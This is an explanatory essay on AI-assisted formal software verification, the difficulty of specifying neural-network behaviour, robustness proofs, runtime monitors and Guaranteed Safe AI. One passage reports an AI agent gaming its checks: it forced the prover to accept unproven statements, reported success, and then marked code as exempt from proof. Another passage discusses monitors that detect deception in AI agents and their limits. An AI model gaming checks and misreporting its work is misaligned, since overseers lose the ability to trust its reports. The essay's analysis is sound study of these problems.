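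The largest project so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with researchers at the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles puts them at a billion. Even the lower figure is 375 times the size of seL4's proof. Because these libraries already existed, the project also weakens the 2017 advice against verifying existing code. That advice was based on how much expert labour verification took, and AI now does much of that labour. Claude worked on the compiled code, so the proofs do not assume that the compiler is correct.

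It is less clear how well these results carry over to larger systems. Galois is developing *Metron*, a benchmark for AI proof on real industrial software, because existing tests rely too heavily on toy examples.

### Faults that survived the proofs

Philipp's software contained defects even though every proof obligation had passed. In the secure-login protocol SSH, each side computes its keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The order was not in the specification, so the prover could not detect the swap. The initial handshake still worked because it did not depend on that order. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote a step that was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme, and published test values for the larger versions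 exposed the error.

The agent also cheated when it could not prove some obligations. It used a command that makes the prover accept a statement without proof, then reported success. After Philipp banned this use of the command, the agent marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof instead.

Other faults were in the software that verified programs depend on. In early 2026 an AI agent rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer then had another agent test the program on malformed files. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, but it found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and a serious error in the Lean runtime, the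 supporting code that Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23, and the program then tries to read far more data than the space can hold. This is the same kind of overflow as in the binary-search example.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of that theorem as checked. Lean's developers have since patched it. Such bugs complicate Kleppmann's argument that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense along the way, because a small, verified checker makes it virtually impossible to slip a false proof through. They matter more when an agent writes the proofs, since it may look for ways around a check, as Philipp's agent did when it could not pass one honestly.

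### Why the specification is now the harder part

A working checker rejects a wrong proof, and the agent can try again without help. The checker can't catch a wrong specification, because only people know what they wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Kleppmann expected this shift but considered it progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

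That is true of programs with an agreed purpose. For these, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one, as Cryptol users had long done. Some properties, such as memory safety, have nearly the same definition for every program, which helps explain why large projects can prove them for many programs at once. Cook suggests choosing a few properties that matter, for instance that a system never writes passwords to its logs, and leaving the rest open.

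Many programs have no agreed, precise definition of what they should do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating-system cores are unusual in having clean definitions. Verification is "merely expensive", it says, when there is a good specification. But customers may hand over two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements, and often have never considered the cases a formal specification must settle. The author adds that even Claude can't tell people what to want.

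The article's main example is PDF. The format has a published standard, but many real files break its rules, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way so that users can open them. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF in a DARPA project, but the specification didn't match what real readers do or settle what they should do. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish specifications that machines can check. Such a specification would have exposed the swapped SSH values. For PDF, people would first have to agree on which rule-breaking files a reader should accept.

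## Can the same methods give assurance about AI?

Engineers can prove some properties of small neural networks, and they can use verified code to limit what a larger network can do. Neither method helps much when nobody can write down what the network should do. Launchbury raised this difficulty in 2017, and it remains even though AI has since become far better at reasoning.

### Launchbury's remarks of 2016 and 2017

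In June 2016 the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop on the safety and control of AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Launchbury, then at DARPA, among the speakers on applications and safety requirements. According to an attendee's published notes, he divided AI into systems that describe, predict or explain, in increasing order of difficulty. He said that systems that explain would need to make decisions in a way people can inspect. Someone asked him whether countries racing to develop AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". He answered "fast and secure" and said that he wasn't concerned. He also said that secure designs for the internet had once existed, but that an open and flexible one was widely adopted instead. That history is a reason to doubt that AI development will be "fast and secure", and the notes don't record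 why he expected AI to turn out differently.

Launchbury set out his view of machine learning in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He described a first wave of AI, in which experts write the rules, as in tax software, and a second wave, in which systems learn statistical patterns from data. He thought the second wave was essential for dealing with the physical world. No car finished DARPA's 2004 desert race for driverless cars, partly because the cars could not tell rocks from shadows. Five finished in 2005, after teams began using machine learning.

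But he called these systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". In one of his examples, a network correctly identifies a panda. An engineer then adds a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the network reports a gibbon with 99% certainty. A network can have a high average score on ordinary test pictures and still fail this way, because those pictures don't contain patterns designed to fool it. Launchbury hoped for a third wave of systems that could explain their answers, for instance by saying that a picture shows a cat because the animal has fur and paws.

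He also wrote that second-wave systems had "minimal capability to reason". That is no longer true, since systems trained on data now write long machine-checked proofs.

His main statement on verification is the abstract of a keynote. He used it in 2017 at HCSS, a conference on high-confidence software, when his biography still placed him at DARPA (Launchbury, 2017, *Keynote Presentation*), and again that September at a functional-programming conference in Oxford. In *Assuring AI*, the Oxford version, Launchbury (2017) found it ironic that demand for verification was spreading to AI just as verifying ordinary systems software was becoming feasible. He asked how anyone could verify face recognition "when it is not clear even how to state a correctness property", and how to attempt to verify a self-driving car. He promised "some ideas" for making a start.

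Ścibior, then a doctoral student in machine learning, reported on the Oxford keynote in *Artificial Intelligence at ICFP* (2017). He gave two examples of properties one would want to ensure: a face recogniser should not mistake cats for humans, and a car should not run over pedestrians. He wrote that neither can be stated precisely in a formal language that a neural network can interpret. He had often heard machine-learning researchers call the problem important but had yet to see a feasible solution, and he mentioned none from the keynote.

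### Why better reasoning does not supply a specification

The specification for the binary-search formula took one line because it refers only to numbers inside the program. A face recogniser takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a name. To specify that the name is right, someone would have to define precisely which arrangements of pixels show that person's face, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a network.

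So the specification problem doesn't depend on Launchbury's outdated view of reasoning. A more capable network may make fewer mistakes, but people still have to decide what they want from it, as they do with ordinary software.

Some learning methods do have clear specifications. The organisers of the 2017 HCSS conference asked how existing techniques could help build a case for trusting machine learning. One answer was the HCSS talk *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update, or Verified Learning Without Regret* (2017), about a method that repeatedly chooses among several options. The method gives each option a weight and reduces the weights of those that do badly. In the long run, it does nearly as well on average as the best single option. The speaker used an interactive theorem prover to show that a program for this method was functionally correct. The guarantee covers only the learning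 procedure, so the program can satisfy it and still choose badly if every option is bad.

### Proving that small changes do not matter

For a trained network, researchers often try to prove a more modest property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance r, if every input within distance r of x gets the same label as x. This rules out tricks like the one with the panda, at least for pictures close to x. *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2018) described progress on automated techniques for checking image classifiers against small changes to their inputs.

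A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is enough to show how a proof can work. It computes:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- score = h1 − h2 + 0.5

A positive score means class A. For the input (1.0, 0.5), h1 and h2 are both 0.5, so the score is 0.5 and the label is A.

If each input can move by up to 0.1, x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x1 − x2 is smallest at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and largest at 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A similar calculation gives the same limits for h2. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.1 and at most 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9. Because the score is always positive, these few sums prove the label for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

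This method, called interval bounds, fails when the inputs can move by 0.2:

| Each input may move by | Limits for h1 and for h2 | Interval bounds on the score | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The lower bound of −0.3 combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 to be 0.8, with the largest h2, which requires x1 to be 1.2, so no single input can produce it. In this region h1 and h2 are both positive, so x1 cancels out and the score is 1.5 − 2 × x2. Since x2 is at most 0.7, the score is at least 0.1 and the label doesn't change. The interval method can't prove this because it doesn't track that h1 and h2 both depend on x1. It can certify this label only for movements below 0.125, although the label holds for any movement below 0.25.

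More precise methods track such connections, or consider separately the cases where each max returns zero or a positive number. Two such units give at most four cases, but 100 can give more than 10³⁰. Good solvers can skip many of them, but the work still grows quickly. Inspired Research (2017), Oxford's computer-science magazine, called scaling up to large images the main obstacle to proving self-driving cars safe. *Formal methods + AI*, from Launchbury's company Galois, likewise says of machine learning in general that most methods proposed so far work only on relatively small trained models. It adds that each training run produces a different network, so engineers may need a new proof whenever they retrain.

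Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, is more dismissive. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. He also argued that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and that this makes their conclusions irrelevant. This second objection is too strong for small networks, because a tool can widen its bounds to allow for rounding. In a deep network, though, the bounds may already be too loose, and allowing for rounding loosens them further.

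A successful proof doesn't show that the label is right. If the input (1.0, 0.5) belongs to class B, the calculation above proves that the network mislabels it and every nearby input. A network that answered "A" to everything would be perfectly robust. The proof also doesn't cover a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose, because the pixels in that picture may differ greatly from those in any picture the engineers checked.

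In some fields, engineers can take better specifications from science. Galois reports checking neural networks for an automated insulin pump against known facts of physiology. One such fact might be that extra insulin does not raise blood sugar if nothing else changes. These checks can catch a network whose predictions contradict physiology, but the facts don't define the correct prediction for each patient.

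### Looking inside large models

With large language models, people worry less about pixels than about behaviour such as deception. If researchers knew exactly which internal computations amount to deception, they could try to write a specification about them. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how its models work by breaking them into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

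The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, hopes to provide a weaker form of assurance than proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to watch a model during training, record the structure it acquires, and use that structure to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. They would not need to see a failure first, which is useful because random tests can easily miss rare ones. Winer describes the process as a hope and says several ingredients are still missing. Even if the estimated risk were small, individual failures would still be possible.

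### Putting a verified guard around the network

Engineers can also leave the network unproved and put a verified runtime monitor around it, with a simple backup controller that takes over when the monitor triggers the switch. The proof then covers only the monitor and the backup, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while stopping. A monitor that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is within 50 metres, plus a margin, can therefore prevent a collision whatever the network commands, unless the obstacle was already too close when it appeared.

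The braking figure is an assumption, and it will be wrong on ice. One of the faults that the Red Team found in a HACMS ground vehicle came from a poor model of braking. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If that comes from the same network that recognises pedestrians, and the network misses one, the monitor won't intervene, even though its proof is still valid. To guard against mistakes in perception, a monitor may need perception of its own, which often means another learned component that no one can fully specify.

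A different sensor, such as radar, can help because it measures distance without having to recognise a pedestrian, though a monitor that brakes for every radar echo may stop the car for harmless objects. Engineers can also compare two separate perception systems. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But if dark clothing at night confuses both, the rate could be as bad as one in 1,000. Independence is hard to establish, particularly when both systems learned from similar data.

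The HACMS geofence was an easier case, because it only had to compare the aircraft's position with a fixed boundary. A similar monitor could keep an aircraft flown by learned software inside the same boundary, and seL4 could prevent that software from bypassing the monitor to control the motors. This is an inference from the HACMS results, and Launchbury doesn't draw the parallel in his keynote abstract.

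The perception problem is harder for monitors of AI agents, because these monitors must detect bad intentions or deception in a model's behaviour. Lindsey worries that monitors which check only a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but its researchers do not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

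### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious kind of guard. It needs a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then establish that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In one version, the AI must submit a proof with each proposed solution, and a "gatekeeper" checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails.

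In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues for systems so secure that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, however intelligent the attacker. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, advises extreme scepticism about promises of strong near-term guarantees against major AI threats. Steve Omohundro, who wrote about provably safe systems with Tegmark, accepted most of Dickson's specific criticisms in a reply, but he expected AI to become much better at mathematics, and attackers to become much more powerful, within a decade. He has been right about the mathematics, but easier proofs don't establish whether the world model is accurate.

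Hatfield-Dodds's central complaint is that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro for machines that make DNA. He argues that proving each sequence safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro answers that the two of them instead meant that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would have to refuse all others. He adds that every branch of engineering uses simplified models and designs its products so that those models apply. The reply works because it is easy to specify whether a sequence is on a list. The board would still have to judge the biology, and it would sometimes be wrong. Researchers would also have to wait for it to approve anything new. For many uses of AI, no such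 list is possible. For example, nobody could list all the acceptable answers a medical adviser might give.

A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to think that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The same critic thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This second point is mistaken, because a guarantee that depends on a world model gives engineers good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong, just as a proof about braking gives them reason to measure the grip of the road.

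Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people will keep using the gatekeeper. Some advocates would replace independent AI agents with tools that only solve stated problems. He replies that a user can turn such a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, connecting the answer to a robot and repeating the request in a loop. Omohundro accepts that this is a danger, especially if small models that run on a phone become capable of serious harm. He proposes building infrastructure that even a hostile AI cannot break into.

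### Galois and ARIA turn to software

Galois now concentrates on outputs that are easier to specify. Its *AI + formal methods* says AI is "not reliable or trustworthy on its own" and offers formal methods as a way to check critical results. The examples include verifying old networking software and translating C programs into Rust, a safer language, but none involves proving that a neural network interprets images correctly.

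The British research agency ARIA has moved in a similar direction. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann (2026) sets out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*, judging timely international agreement less likely and putting more weight on making society resilient to AI. The programme also shifted £18 million from training models to tools for formal modelling and proof, because AI had advanced faster than expected. It is starting with cybersecurity and cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attack.

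ARIA still aims to give assurance about systems that contain neural networks. Ammann proposes to certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, and hopes to use "neural certificates" where no one can find an ordinary proof. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. For example, if a controller halves a car's distance from the centre of its lane at every step, that distance can serve as the certificate. It is never negative and it always shrinks, so the car must approach the centre. For a complicated system, a neural network can learn a function to serve as the certificate, and a separate program can check it. The checker has to bound the values of a neural network over a whole region, as in the local-robustness example, though engineers may be able to keep this network small. The result still depends on an accurate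 model of the car and the road.
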